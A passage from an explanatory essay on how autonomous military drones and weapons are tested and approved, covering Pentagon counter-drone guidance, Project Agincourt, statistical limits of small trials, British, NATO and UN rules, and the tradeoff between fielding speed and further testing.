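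Officials also have a new incentive to approve requests, because anyone who rejects one must provide a signed explanation. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported that the 5 November version requires officials to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The correction concerned which lawyers handle the reviews. Recording the risk of delay is useful, but an official who is unsure about a weapon may find it easier to approve it than to defend a refusal.

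### Project Agincourt and evidence from combat

Two days after signing the counter-drone memorandum, Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare a new Autonomous Warfare Command. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reported that the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, want the command to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. In an October letter quoted by MeriTalk, they wrote that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine "which systems scale, and which are cut", and that nobody would declare the new systems ready on paper.

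Evidence from use is valuable because it includes real crews, and sometimes a real enemy. But a competition with few trials can reward luck. Suppose ten drones each succeed 80% of the time, and each makes 20 attempts. There is about a 51% chance that at least one will succeed 19 or 20 times, and so appear at least 95% reliable. Judges can avoid this mistake by giving the winner a fresh set of trials and ignoring its earlier score.

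Combat results have other biases. Like the Ukrainian hit rates, they may reflect easy targets or include hits on the wrong vehicle. The project could correct for these biases by recording the conditions of each use and confirming what the drone hit.

The organisations that test a system may also have an interest in the results. The National Law Review lists a joint task force as responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. Combining these duties brings soldiers into the tests early, as the Defense Science Board wanted, but a task force eager to deploy a system may be reluctant to fail it. An independent office should at least be able to see the raw results and repeat the most important trials.

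### Does evidence from one theatre hold in another?

West and Strasiser expect commanders in Europe and the Pacific to need different mixes of systems. Success in one theatre is therefore limited evidence of success in the other.

If testers record results separately for each condition, they can adjust for a different mix of conditions. In the invented drone's test results, the error limit at midday was 1% over dry ground and 5% over wet ground. In a theatre where 90% of use is over dry ground, the combined limit is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%. Where 80% of use is over wet ground, the combined limit is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 5% = 4.2%.

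This adjustment works only if the tests included every important condition in the new theatre and the error rate under each condition stays the same. A rice field and a muddy European track are both wet ground, but a classifier's error rate may be very different on each. The enemy may also use different vehicles and camouflage, or have studied how the drone performed in the first theatre. Evidence about engines and batteries probably transfers better than evidence about recognising targets, though heat, cold and salt water can affect hardware.

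A short local trial is a good way to check for a large drop in performance. Thirty independent trials will reveal at least one failure 99.9% of the time if the drone's failure rate has risen to 20%, and 79% of the time if it has risen to 5%. They cannot show that the drone still meets its original 1% limit, but they take little time and could prevent a serious mistake.

### British, NATO and UN rules

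America's allies use different wording for human control. According to The Cove, an Australian Army professional site, Australia's coalition partners use three policy formulations. Britain's calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under its 2022 policy, this can mean live supervision or limits that people set in advance. The second option depends heavily on whether those limits match the conditions in which the weapon operates.

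The UK Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It applies to AI throughout British defence, so it would cover an unarmed reconnaissance drone. It requires named senior officers to take responsibility for AI, and it requires project teams to assess ethical risks and manage them throughout a system's life.

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. Two of them closely resemble the Pentagon's own. Under these two, members should test AI within well-defined uses throughout its life, and be able to detect unintended consequences and disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles set no error rates and leave most enforcement to member states.

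The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that a growing number of states and organisations want regulation or a ban. In a General Assembly committee in November 2025, 156 states backed a resolution that urged completion of the talks with a view to negotiations, and five opposed it, including the United States and Russia. The convention's expert group works by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement.

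The group's mandate ran until the convention's review conference in November 2026. No protocol adopted there could have taken effect by the end of the year, because a protocol takes effect only six months after 20 states have accepted it.

| Rules | Before fielding | During use | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Realistic tests, senior reviews, retesting after changes | Limits on time and area, status display, means of deactivation, monitoring of changed conditions | Binding within the US department, with waivers |
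| US targeting doctrine (April 2026) | Testing requirements not public | Foresees human monitoring of actions that AI starts | Unpublished doctrine |
| NSPM-11 (June 2026) | Standard test methods, reliable and robust design | Ability to monitor and correct systems | Presidential order that calls for further rules |
| US counter-drone memorandum (September 2026) | Reuse of approvals and test results, interim approvals | Leaves existing rules on use unchanged | Binding within the US department |
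| JSP 936 (2024) | Risk assessment, testing, named senior officers | Continued management of risks | Binding within UK defence |
| NATO principles (2021) | Testing within well-defined uses | Detection of unintended consequences, means of deactivation | Political commitment |
| UN draft text | Testing, legal review, training | Human judgement and control, limits on targets, time and area | None at the end of 2026 |

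Neither the American directive nor NATO's principles require a system to report its chance of being right. An approving authority could close much of this gap without new legislation by deciding that "system status" includes a tested estimate of competence and a warning when no estimate is available.

### The dispute over speed

Hegseth argues for faster fielding because "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The same article attributes about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine to drones. A base that waits a year for a better-tested defence may lose people whom an imperfect one would have saved. And if the enemy changes its drones every two months, a six-month test may measure performance against drones no longer in use.

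Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited human judgement (Gallego, 2026). DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. An incident of this kind might also cause a host country to close its bases to US forces, which would give an enemy a reason to provoke one. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, can foresee AI choosing targets but insisted that people must first be confident it will use violence only where they intend. Anthropic, which supplies AI to the Pentagon, has argued that the technology is not yet reliable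 enough for fully autonomous weapons.

A simple calculation shows what the two sides need to estimate. Suppose a weapon would save s lives a month, and further testing would take T months. There is a chance q that the weapon has a serious hidden fault, testing would find it with probability d, and an undiscovered fault would kill H people. Further testing saves more lives than it costs if:

q × d × H > s × T

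With invented values of 20% for q, 80% for d and 30 deaths for H, testing saves 4.8 lives on average. If the weapon would save two lives a month, a six-month delay would mean 12 more deaths, so the army should field it now. If it would save one life every five months, the same delay would mean 1.2 more deaths, and the army should keep testing. The army may therefore be right to field a weapon at a base under daily attack while it keeps testing an identical one meant for a quiet base.

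Officials can estimate s more easily when the enemy attacks every week, and the new memorandum requires them to record delays. The chance of a hidden fault is harder to estimate, partly because the army is thinking of skipping the tests that would reveal it. An office that records only the harm from delay will tend to field weapons too early.

Limited testing also moves work to the operators. Suppose an authority gives the invented drone interim approval after 59 clean trials instead of 299. The patrol must then allow for an error rate of up to 5% instead of 1%. In effect, it carries out the remaining 240 trials itself, possibly under fire and often without being able to find out what the drone detected. Interim approval is a reasonable compromise if it covers only the tested conditions, expires on a fixed date and comes with enough people to check the results. Without those limits, the army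 may never do the missing tests.

### Can testing give soldiers the trust they need?

In "Trust but Verify" (2018), Heather Roff and David Danks argued that armies' current testing cannot give soldiers the trust they need in autonomous weapons. They distinguished trust based on a machine's predictability from the deeper trust people have when they understand another's values, beliefs and dispositions. The first kind is enough for a rifle. But they thought an autonomous weapon could never be predictable enough, because it has to respond to complex and changing situations, so soldiers would need the second kind. They found that existing ways of buying weapons, training soldiers and deploying units gave soldiers no opportunity to develop it.

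Soldiers cannot predict from a weapon's success in tests how it will behave somewhere new. It is unclear whether understanding its "values" would help. An image classifier has no intentions for a patrol to learn, and soldiers who treat it like a comrade may expect common sense that it doesn't have. Understanding values makes more sense with planning agents, because soldiers could learn how an agent weighs speed against risk, but an update might change those priorities overnight.

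Soldiers can manage with less than Roff and Danks wanted if they know the conditions in which the machine is reliable and can tell when it has left them. Directive 3000.09 already requires training on a weapon's limitations, including those an enemy might exploit, and that training could cover both. Instructors could mix errors recorded in testing with correct results and ask crews which labels they would trust. A crew that has seen a drone label a tank as a truck with high confidence is better prepared to question it than a crew that has only been told its error rate.
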